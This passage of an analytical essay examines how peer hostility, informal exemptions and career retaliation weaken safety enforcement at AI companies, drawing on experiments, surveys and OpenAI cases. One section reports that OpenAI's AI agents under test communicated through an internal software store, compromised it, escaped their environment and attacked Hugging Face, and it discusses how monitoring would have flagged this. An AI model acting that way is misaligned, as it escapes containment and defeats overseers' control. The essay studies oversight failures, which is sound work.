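| Punishment only | 14.78 | 12.50 |

The comparison between the last two rows is rough because only three groups played with punishment alone, and those groups also contributed more than the others when there was no punishment, averaging 6.35. When Nikiforakis reshuffled the groups every round, the chance to punish and retaliate raised contributions in two sessions and lowered them in another.

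In the stable groups, punished players retaliated after 30% of punishments, usually at least as severely as they had been punished. Players punished others less often than in an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, which did not allow counter-punishment, even though there was more free riding to punish. Only 30% of punished players contributed more afterwards, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment.

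A single determined free rider was often enough to bring a group's contributions down. In the group that did best, all four members began by contributing similar amounts, and contributions still averaged 10 tokens in the last round.

The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reached the same main conclusion, that cooperators become less willing to punish free riders who can punish them back. Groups earned less than they would have with no punishment, because members spent so much on punishing one another.

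Later results are more mixed. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016) had students play in the same groups for 30 rounds with fixed identification numbers, so that everyone could remember who had done what. They did not find that letting players punish their punishers lowered cooperation, compared with earlier experiments without counter-punishment. Players contributed more when they could send messages, for example to tell a free rider how much people ought to contribute and why.

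Colleagues at an AI company know each other and can talk, so in that respect their situation is closer to this later experiment. A reviewer who explains why she is blocking a launch may meet less hostility than one who just sends a refusal. But in both experiments, players who punished free riders were protecting their own income. An enforcer usually gains nothing personally when a colleague complies.

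Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues tested something nearer to that position in 2014, in a study that Andrighetto and colleagues summarise. One player could take money from another, and a third player, who had lost nothing, could punish the taker. When the taker could retaliate, third players punished much less.

### An experiment in which groups could shut people out

Shunning lets people take revenge at no expense, since they only have to decline to work with someone. Reuben and Stephenson (2012) tested this in *Nobody likes a rat* with 192 students in "societies" of twelve, divided into small organisations, usually of three members.

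In each of nine rounds, the computer gave every member of a three-person organisation a random "true" income between 0 and 300 points. Members then stated their income, truthfully or not, and received the amount they stated. Everyone in the organisation saw both figures and could report the organisation to a central authority. If anyone did, each member who had overstated lost three times the overstatement. A student who drew 100 and stated 300 would gain 300 if nobody reported, but lose 300 overall if somebody did.

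Reporting earned no reward, and a colleague's lie took no money from anyone else in the organisation, so students who reported liars were not trying to recover their own losses.

After every third round, the computer removed one random member from each three-person organisation. In the Random treatment, it assigned them to new places at random. In the Selection treatment, they could join an organisation only if all its current members accepted them. Before voting, members saw each candidate's average stated income and whether the candidate had recently reported anyone or paid a penalty for lying. Candidates whom no organisation accepted sat out the next three rounds and earned nothing.

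Members vetoed 70% of the candidates who had reported a lie, compared with 48% of those who had not. Entry had to be unanimous, so if the two remaining members of an organisation voted independently at those rates, they would admit only 9% of candidates who had reported a lie and 27% of those who had not. Candidates with suspiciously high stated incomes, who had probably lied, had the lowest veto rate, at 30%.

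Members who had not lied in the previous rounds were also more likely to veto a candidate who had reported someone. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest people know they may be tempted to lie one day and would rather not have an informer around when that happens. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who follows every testing rule may still prefer a reviewer who would overlook a missed test in a bad week.

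The threat of exclusion made students less likely to report lies. When they saw someone else lie, they reported it 32% of the time in the Random treatment but 17% of the time in the Selection treatment. The share of lies that led to a penalty was also lower under Selection, at 24% compared with 56%. Lying was already more common under Selection in the first three rounds, before anyone had voted, so students seem to have expected others to be reluctant to report.

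Reuben and Stephenson found that reporting fell mainly because honest students saw fewer lies, as the votes tended to separate the people who reported from the people who lied. An honest student who saw a lie was about as willing to report it in either treatment. A safety reviewer may lose her influence in the same way. If the teams most likely to cut corners can choose who reviews them, or can leave a strict reviewer out of their meetings, she may find very little to report even though her principles haven't changed.

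Reporting would probably be more popular in a safety dispute than it was in the experiment, because the lies in the experiment harmed no other student, and people may be more grateful to someone who reports a real danger. No student was assigned to enforce the rules, either, so a candidate who had reported someone had chosen to do so, and members could take that choice as a sign of what she would do next.

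### When an enforcer gives up

A small example with invented numbers shows how hostility can stop enforcement. A reviewer finds that a team has skipped a required test. Blocking the launch is worth 10 points to her, for the sake of her conscience and professional pride, and costs 2 points in time and argument. Each hostile colleague has a one-in-four chance of punishing her for it, and each punishment would cost her 8 points. The expected cost per hostile colleague is therefore 2 points, and with *h* hostile colleagues her net gain from blocking the launch is

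10 − 2 − 2*h*.

With three hostile colleagues, she still gains 2 points and blocks the launch. With four she breaks even, and with five she lets the launch proceed.

That limit depends on how much she cares about the rule. If she values enforcing a minor paperwork rule at 4 points, one hostile colleague brings her to break-even. If she thinks a violation could kill people, she might value acting at 30 points and reach break-even only with 14 hostile colleagues. Peer pressure should therefore weaken the enforcement of minor rules first, which fits the police officers who would report a stolen watch but not a free meal. This is a problem because a skipped test often looks minor until something goes wrong.

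An enforcer's job also gives her a reason to act that a volunteer lacks. If her manager would penalise her by 6 points for ignoring the skipped test, she can tolerate seven hostile colleagues, instead of four, before acting leaves her worse off than ignoring it. If her manager would prefer that she ignore it, the limit falls below four.

Enforcers also protect one another by sharing the hostility, so losing one can end enforcement. Suppose four such reviewers, none facing the manager's penalty, divide the work equally, and 12 hostile colleagues are spread evenly among them. Each reviewer faces three and keeps enforcing. If one reviewer leaves and the company does not replace her, the other three face four each and only break even. If one of them then gives up, the last two face six each and stop too.

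The example treats every hostile colleague as equally harmful, which is too simple. Losing one close friend may hurt more than coldness from ten strangers. A single hostile engineer may also matter more than all the others if he controls the data the reviewer needs.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

Peer pressure on people who enforce safety rules is probably strong in a company whose employees share a mission, have close friends at work and own its shares. Colleagues who believe in the mission may see an objection as disloyal as well as inconvenient. If a safety reviewer delays a launch and the share price falls by 1% as a result, an engineer with $2 million of shares loses $20,000, even if he works on something unrelated. But owning shares can also make employees cautious, because a disaster could cost them far more than a delay.

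A police officer may need her partner to help her in a fight, so losing his goodwill could get her hurt. A reviewer at an AI company whom engineers dislike does not face this physical danger.

AI staff can also leave more easily, since other companies want their skills. That makes shunning less frightening, but the rule may still go unenforced. If a reviewer moves to a friendlier company, the hostile colleagues she leaves behind get what they wanted. Leaving also protects her less if the people she annoyed have friends at the next company.

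Police officers in both forces in the table agreed that taking bribes was wrong, but AI engineers may sincerely disagree about whether a missed test creates any danger, because the harm the test guards against may never have happened. Officers reported what they considered serious, so a safety rule whose importance is disputed is likely to get less support from colleagues than a rule against theft.

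### The staff letters of 2023 and 2026

The most visible case of united staff pressure at an AI company came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 500 employees, including several executives, initially signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated him. By Monday afternoon, more than 700 of about 770 staff had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Altman soon returned.

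The clearest evidence of pressure concerns Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of the board that had dismissed Altman. Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal and signed the letter. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that staff had increasingly pressed him over the weekend to change his position. Some of this pressure may have been honest disagreement with a decision that many employees thought disastrous. In their letter, employees accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company".

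There is much less evidence that ordinary employees pressed each other to sign. In the online discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter with no inside information suggested that employees might have signed because, if Altman came back, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for his return.

The number of signatures is not enough to determine how many employees signed because of pressure. About 700 would have signed if 91% of employees sincerely wanted Altman back, but also if 75% wanted him back and two thirds of the others signed to avoid standing out. The pressure could also have grown as the letter spread. An employee who hadn't signed was one of about 270 when the letter had 500 signatures, and one of about 70 when it had 700. Because executives were among the early signatories, employees who felt pressure might have worried more about their superiors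 than about their peers.

The letter is also an imperfect example of staff turning on enforcers. Most of the directors were not employees, and they said they dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, not a breach of safety policy. But when OpenAI's staff saw an act of oversight as a threat to the company, nearly all of them publicly opposed it within three days. Reviewers therefore have good reason to consider how colleagues might react if they block an important launch.

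AI staff have also organised in favour of caution. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Where many colleagues hold such views, peer pressure can help to enforce a safety policy, because a reviewer who slows work down may find allies and an engineer who mocks her may lose standing.

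But asking a government to slow the whole industry is easier than accepting a delay to one's own project. No signatory had to give up a launch to sign the letter, and a slowdown that covers every company would not put their employer at a disadvantage. Someone could sign it sincerely and still resent the reviewer who holds up her work, just as officers in Agency 23 condemned bribery but would not report it.

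Researchers could test this directly with the scenario method that Klockars and colleagues used on police. They could describe a team that skips a required safety test and ask employees at several AI companies how serious that is, whether they would report it, and whether they would want someone who reported it on their own team.

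## Unwritten exemptions for powerful insiders

An informal exemption exists when a reviewer cannot apply a rule to the most powerful people in the company. For example, a star researcher's project goes ahead without a test that every other project needs, nobody writes down why, and the staff learn not to ask. This can happen even when the reviewer has friendly colleagues and a secure job.

### What counts as an informal exemption

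A documented waiver also lets someone skip a rule, but a person with the authority to grant it has approved it and recorded the reason. If a chief executive signs a note allowing a launch before one test is finished, the board can later read the note and judge the reason.

Many safety rules call for judgement, so using it is not in itself an exemption. If a policy requires "adequate" safeguards, an officer who accepts modest safeguards for a weak model is applying the rule. But she is granting an exemption if she would have refused a junior team that brought the same evidence.

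A rule that nobody follows exempts everyone equally, but it is dangerous because the company can suddenly enforce it against one person. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, say something like this happened to them. They write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that conduct "considered normal last month" may now be grounds for dismissal. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

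Informal exemptions are even harder for outsiders to detect than retaliatory firings, because a skipped review doesn't produce a fired employee who might complain. Outsiders often can't tell whether a rule has ever stopped anything. Zico Kolter, who led the safety committee of OpenAI's board, would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

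### How an exemption starts

Suppose an AI company's best-known researcher wants staff to start using a new model on Friday, but the required review takes two weeks. He asks the reviewer to finish the review after the launch. She has reasons to agree. The model is probably fine, he has been right before, and she may have to defend a refusal to the chief executive. If she refuses, he can ask her manager, who says yes without telling her.

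Skipping a review usually causes no harm, because most models would have passed anyway. If one launch in twenty has a serious flaw, there is a 77% chance that five unreviewed launches in a row will all turn out fine. People then take the good results as evidence that the review was unnecessary.

The next team that wants to skip the review can ask why the researcher was allowed to. The reviewer can hardly reply that he is more important than they are. If she gives way, the exemption spreads. If she refuses, her decision looks personal because the rule no longer applies to everyone, and it may provoke the kind of hostility from colleagues that makes enforcers give up.

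Eventually she may stop sending review requests to prominent people. Nobody then has to request or grant an exemption, so an investigator would not find a decision to exempt them.

### Three launches out of twenty

Important projects are the most likely to get exemptions, so a company can follow its rules most of the time and still leave most of the danger unchecked. Suppose a company launches 20 products in a year. Seventeen reach 1 million users each and three reach 50 million each, so those three account for 150 million of the 167 million users, or about 90%, assuming nobody uses two products. Suppose also that each launch has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that a review catches 80% of such flaws before release.

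| Launches that skip review | Share of launches reviewed | Expected users exposed to a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.34 million |
| Three small ones | 85% | 3.58 million |
| The three large ones | 85% | 15.34 million |
| All | 0% | 16.70 million |

In either of the middle rows, the company could truthfully report that it reviewed 85% of its launches, but more than four times as many users are exposed when the large launches skip review. Reviewing only the small launches provides about a tenth of the protection of reviewing every launch.

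Exempting large launches from review can expose more users to serious flaws even if the company's best engineers work on those launches and make fewer mistakes. If their chance of a serious flaw is only 2%, skipping their reviews still raises the expected number of exposed users from 0.94 million to 3.34 million. It would make sense to use the reviewers' time on small launches instead only if the best engineers were almost perfect.

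### Whether powerful people get off lightly elsewhere

Research on other professions is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used a public register to study misconduct by American financial advisers. They found that about half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and that many of those soon found work at other firms. Advisers who committed the same kind of offence were therefore not all dismissed.

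Their later paper, *When Harry Fired Sally* (2022), examined who got the lenient treatment. After misconduct, women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones in the industry. Differences in productivity, type of job and kind of misconduct did not explain the gap, which was smaller at firms with more female managers. This is evidence that punishment depends partly on who the offender is, but it concerns gender and doesn't establish that firms spare their highest earners.

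In a 2017 paper on workplace ostracism, Matthew Quade, Rebecca Greenbaum and Oleg Petrenko found that colleagues were less inclined to shun an unethical co-worker who performed well. If the same holds at AI companies, colleagues will disapprove less of a brilliant engineer who skips tests than of a mediocre one, and will give less support to a reviewer who challenges the brilliant one.

By contrast, a well-known study of scientists found that eminent ones suffered a larger penalty than obscure ones when a paper was retracted for fraud or misconduct, though not when it was retracted for an honest mistake. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), by Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. After a retraction, citations to the scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% on average.

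*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), by Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues, studied how team members shared the blame for a retracted paper. Eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone famous. Prominence may protect people when it is unclear who was at fault, but hurt them when it is clear.

Both studies measure how other scientists reacted after a retraction, so they leave out scientists whose institutions never investigated them. A famous professor might be less likely to face an inquiry but lose more standing if one finds against them. The Wells Fargo scandal fits that pattern. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for abuses such as opening accounts that customers had not asked for, while the executive who ran their division stayed in charge. A 2017 report by the bank's independent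 directors found that its central risk staff had deferred too much to that division. After the scandal became public, the board took back tens of millions of dollars in pay from her and the chief executive.

Being hard to replace can protect a whole unit. Louise Casey's 2023 review of London's Metropolitan Police found some of the worst behaviour in specialist firearms units. Their officers volunteer to carry guns and can stop volunteering, which gives a commander a reason to avoid confronting them. Managers at an AI company have a similar reason to avoid confronting their top researchers, since any competitor would hire them.

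### OpenAI's deployment safety board

The most serious allegations of bypassed review at an AI company concern OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked. In May 2026 she testified that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

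Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, which was then unreleased. According to Hagey, Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

When PYMNTS asked OpenAI about Toner's podcast interview, the company pointed to an existing statement in which Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, said that an outside law firm had examined Altman's dismissal and concluded that it was not based on concerns about product safety or security. The statement does not address whether Altman misinformed the directors about safety reviews.

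A second insider has since made a similar allegation under oath. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The jury saw her testimony in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI by Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it (Axios, 2026, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*).

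Musk's lawyer went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, with no safety review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. But Schizer assumed that the lawyer's version was true, and Murati's claim about what Altman told her doesn't establish that the release was unreviewed.

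If Murati's account is right, the incident shows how someone can get around a review without openly asking for an exemption. Unless an enforcer checks with the lawyers herself, she will find it much harder to argue with an executive who says they have already cleared a launch than with one who says the launch is urgent. A rule that such clearances count only in writing would have made the dispute easy to settle.

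### The week of testing for GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a less clear case, because the company did run the safety tests. GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The team did the evaluations in one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before testing began.

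OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". He also said that leaders including Murati had agreed in April to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

The fallback plan is the best point in the company's defence, because a reviewer who can substitute another model without moving the launch date faces far less resistance than one who has to cancel the launch. But the plan helped only if people had time to recognise an alarming result, and the preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

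This evidence suggests that OpenAI rushed its review of GPT-4o but did not exempt the model from it. The employees who complained expected the model to pass, so they thought the rush mostly harmed the review procedure. The preparedness representative seems to have shared some of that worry, since he said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

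### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two years later, OpenAI employees again complained that a release schedule was driving the tests. On 29 September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the report's text in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

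OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His reply appears in a longer Chinese account of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

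The Times saw the emails, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the two employees. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives took up the warnings in October and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter.

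OpenAI's own account shows that it had other chances to intervene. According to its August 2026 technical report on the incident, its AI agents began using an internal software store called Artifactory in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, the agents compromised the store and caused an outage. Later that month, they used another flaw in it to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

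OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. This was reasonable, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about its ability to attack. But a company can switch off a model's refusals and still monitor its behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitoring the company uses on public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour. In a later replay, the company's new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay of a known attack is an easier test than a live one, but the result suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful.

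Whether this was an informal exemption is harder to say, because it was one only if OpenAI applied a rule to other projects and not to this one. The obvious candidate is the Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development, which applies only to models at the "Critical" level. No model had that label when the tests ran. After the breach, the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on that point and called the incident unprecedented.

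If OpenAI honestly underestimated the model, as its chief scientist said, it misjudged whether the rule applied. If people avoided the label because it would slow the release, they in effect exempted the model without having to break a rule. The emails fit either explanation. The executives may have thought the model was too weak to need watching and also been in a hurry.

Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the everyday security decisions with the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. When someone who helps decide on security is also a top executive with an interest in releasing models on time, the people running an urgent project don't need to ask anyone else for an exemption.

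Some of OpenAI's security problems did not involve favoured insiders. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. Loose access for everyone is a weak rule, which the company can fix by tightening it. It would create an exemption if it restricted access for most staff but let senior people keep theirs.

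### What the written policies allow

Safety policies also contain formal exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

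OpenAI's clause relies on public notice, while Anthropic's nearest equivalent relies on the consent of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consent is the stronger check if the directors and trustees are willing to refuse, but public notice is more useful if they aren't, because it lets employees and regulators object.

OpenAI's chief executive also breaks no rule by deciding on a release without the Safety Advisory Group. But if the chief executive did this for every important launch and no minor one, the result would look just like the 20-launch example.

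Other companies' policies are often too vague to establish what would count as an exemption. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several measure their models' risk against competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, the people most likely to notice that one team's reviews were missing.

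Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that loose wording may be practical while the science is unsettled. It also lowers a company's legal risk under California's SB 53, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise only to "consider" a pause.

### Whether leaders need room to make exceptions

Leaders sometimes need to override a safety rule. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model already in public use, harming 1,000 people a day. A repaired version is ready, but the required review takes 14 days, during which 14,000 more people would be harmed. If releasing the repair immediately carries a 5% chance of a new flaw that would harm 50,000 people, the expected harm is 2,500 people. A chief executive who insisted on the full review would therefore do more harm by following the rule than by overriding it.

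That is a good argument for letting leaders waive the review, but not for leaving the waiver unrecorded. The chief executive could take ten minutes to write down what she waived, why, and for how long, and the review could continue after the release. If the details are sensitive, the record can stay inside the company.

Company lawyers may object that a signed waiver would be damaging evidence if the launch went wrong. Leaders might then refuse exceptions they should grant. But an executive who would approve a shortcut aloud but not in writing probably has doubts about it, and the reviewer deserves to know that before she agrees.

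A more serious objection is that signing waivers can become a habit. In 1985, after damage to the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for flight after flight. In January 1986 the seals failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission on the disaster found that NASA had no system requiring managers at every level to consider such waivers, and that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the constraint.

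## Damage to careers, pay and future work

A reviewer who refuses to grant an exemption risks career retaliation as well as the loss of her colleagues' goodwill. Outsiders see little of this retaliation, and the best-known studies are about people in any job who exposed fraud.

### From missed meetings to blacklisting

In the mildest form, a manager stops inviting the reviewer to launch-planning meetings, so she hears about decisions too late to change them. A manager can go further by taking away her staff or computing power. Testing a large model takes a lot of computing power, and without it she cannot produce the results that would justify a refusal. The company can also reassign her, perhaps on the same salary, to a job where she has nothing to block.

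Poor reviews reduce the bonus of an employee who enforces safety rules and give the company a reason to dismiss her later. If she is dismissed, she loses her salary, any shares she has not yet earned, and sometimes pay she has already earned. If she is blacklisted, other employers also refuse to hire her.

| Form | What the enforcer loses | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from meetings | Information and influence | Nothing |
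| Loss of staff or computing | The means to test | Little, unless the company announces a reorganisation |
| Reassignment | Authority | Sometimes a new job title |
| Poor reviews | Bonus and promotion | Nothing, unless a lawsuit brings out the records |
| Dismissal | Salary and unearned shares | The departure, but rarely the reason |
| Forfeited pay | Savings | Nothing, if the exit terms are secret |
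| Blacklisting | Future jobs | Almost nothing, and she may not know either |

A public count of dismissals leaves out reviewers who kept their titles but lost influence, and it doesn't show what happened to dismissed reviewers afterwards.

*AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) reports that a former research director sued the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in July 2026, alleging nearly the whole range of career damage. She says Mayo hired her to help bring its research into line with federal standards for governing AI, which would make her an enforcer, though not at an AI company. By her account, the retaliation began within days of her February 2025 report to Mayo's legal department. She says leaders dropped her from meetings, replaced her with a subordinate, told her to resign, and put her on a corrective plan because she was a poor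 "cultural fit". Mayo then eliminated her job in a layoff that affected nobody else. She applied for 15 other roles there and got one interview. She also alleges that Mayo marks people who raise compliance concerns as "Not Eligible for Rehire" in outside verification systems that they cannot see.

Mayo's human resources department found that the corrective plan did not violate company policy, and no court has ruled on her claims. In March 2025 Mayo gave her a $7,000 raise and thanked her for being a "valuable partner", which is hard to reconcile with either the criticism that followed a few weeks later or her claim that the retaliation was already under way.

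### Employees who exposed fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each alleged fraud. An employee did so in 27 cases.

Ten of those employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 who were named, 14 (82%) said that the company had fired them, that they had quit under duress, or that their responsibilities had changed significantly. Many said they would not do it again. The lawyer for an employee who had exposed problems at Xerox predicted that his client would never get another job in corporate America.

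Fourteen people out of 17 is a small sample to generalize from. The order of events is also unclear for the five who sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for raising the problem internally or they had exposed the fraud as revenge for losing their jobs.

A larger sample shows milder outcomes. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep a share of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers 897 employees who sued under the Act after first reporting the problem inside the company. Of these, 37% reported being fired, 16% harassed, 10% threatened and 6% demoted. Another 7% quit, and only 20% reported no retaliation.

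Dey and colleagues then traced the careers of 89 of the whistleblowers through a professional networking site. The average gap before their next job was 1.1 years. That job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. None of the six senior managers among them moved straight to a job as good as the one they had left, though six people are too few to generalise from.

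Dey and colleagues also matched 86 of the whistleblowers each with a coworker of similar age and position at the same company who had not sued. Compared with these coworkers, the whistleblowers ended up in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower. This suggests a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year, though neighbourhood income is only a rough guide to what a person earns. The study found no sign that the whistleblowers had more divorces or bankruptcies.

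The False Claims Act also offers a reward, which Dey and colleagues value at $140,000 for the average whistleblower. That would cover the estimated income loss for more than 20 years. But only 18.5% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so on the same figures those whistleblowers received about $760,000 each and the rest received nothing. An employee who reports a skipped safety test at an AI company would usually have no chance of a reward, because the skipped test has not cost the government any money.

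### Scientists who reported misconduct

In 1995 the Research Triangle Institute ran a survey for the US federal office that oversees research integrity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity*, it covered 68 scientists who had reported research misconduct and whose allegations investigators had upheld. More than two thirds said they had suffered some consequence. Two in five had faced pressure to drop the allegation or countercharges of misconduct, one in four said colleagues had ostracised them, and one in five had lost research support.

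Far fewer, about 10%, reported significant consequences such as dismissal or loss of support, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Topics*. That figure is lower than the 82% for corporate fraud partly because the studies counted different things. The science survey counted pressure to withdraw an allegation as a consequence, but Dyck and colleagues would not have.

The institute also surveyed 54 scientists whom investigators had cleared of misconduct in unrelated cases. Three in five said the accusation had harmed them in some way, and one in five said colleagues had ostracised them. These rates are close to those for the whistleblowers. Misconduct investigations seem to hurt people on both sides, so some of the harm to the whistleblowers may have come from being in a long dispute rather than from punishment for reporting.

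Three quarters of the scientists who suffered retaliation for reporting misconduct said they would report it again without hesitation, unlike many of the employees who exposed corporate fraud. This may be because investigators had agreed with every scientist in the sample. Someone who lost a job and was never vindicated might be less willing to report again.

Nobody has managed to repeat the study. *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases* (Greene, Bonito and colleagues, 2011) explains that when the institute tried, the federal office could no longer hand over whistleblowers' names because of a stricter reading of the confidentiality rules, and other ways of finding them failed. Those rules therefore make it hard to find out how well other rules protect whistleblowers' careers. *A pilot study of universities' willingness to solicit whistleblowers*, by Byrn, Redman and Merz, notes that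 the only interview study of whistleblowers in academic research was by then more than two decades old.

### What surveys find about employees and enforcers

Recent figures come mostly from surveys of employees in general. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023 for the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's newest survey, *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023). In the median country, 65% had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. The initiative's earlier research found that the first retaliation comes within three weeks of a report and that further retaliation usually follows over the next year or longer.

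Multiplying the three medians suggests that roughly 22% of all employees experienced retaliation within a year, so respondents must be counting many slights well below dismissal. The initiative's retaliation figures are also hard to compare over time. It reported 22% in the United States for 2013 and 44% in *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), but has since changed its questions and moved from American averages to global medians.

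Reported rates of retaliation also depend on who answers. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation or seen someone suffer for reporting an issue, compared with 16% of employees. Board members may hear about more cases or be more willing to call what they see retaliation.

Unlike these surveys, Case IQ's *Retaliation Against Compliance Officers* covers only internal enforcers. It reports a 2026 survey of 328 compliance professionals, whose job is to make sure a company follows laws and its own rules. Seventy percent said they had experienced retaliation after raising concerns. More than half said nobody took meaningful action when they complained about the retaliation.

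The 70% is not comparable with the 46% for ordinary employees, because it seems to cover whole careers and enforcers raise concerns far more often than other people do. If every concern carried the same 10% chance of retaliation, a compliance officer who raised twelve would have a 72% chance of experiencing it at least once, compared with 10% for an employee who raised one.

The 70% figure may also be too high. Fox notes in *Compliance into the Weeds* that the survey was anonymous. Anonymity encourages candour, but people with a grievance may still have been the most likely to respond. Case IQ, which helped to produce the survey, sells software for handling workplace complaints.

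Research on how compliance officers see their position helps explain why they might be easy to punish. *Legitimating the legitimate* (Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues, 2014) draws on officers' own accounts of the job. Most of their employers had created the post to restore credibility with outsiders, and the officers then struggled for legitimacy inside the company. Den Nieuwenboer said in the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017) that some managers find ethical questions hard to talk about and easy to ignore. A later study by the same team, *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, found that colleagues see compliance officers as a threat and that the officers feel threatened in return.

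Weak standing makes it easier to retaliate against an officer, because an executive who sidelines her can expect few protests from people who already thought of her as an obstacle. But weak standing is not itself retaliation, and these studies do not measure how often officers are retaliated against.

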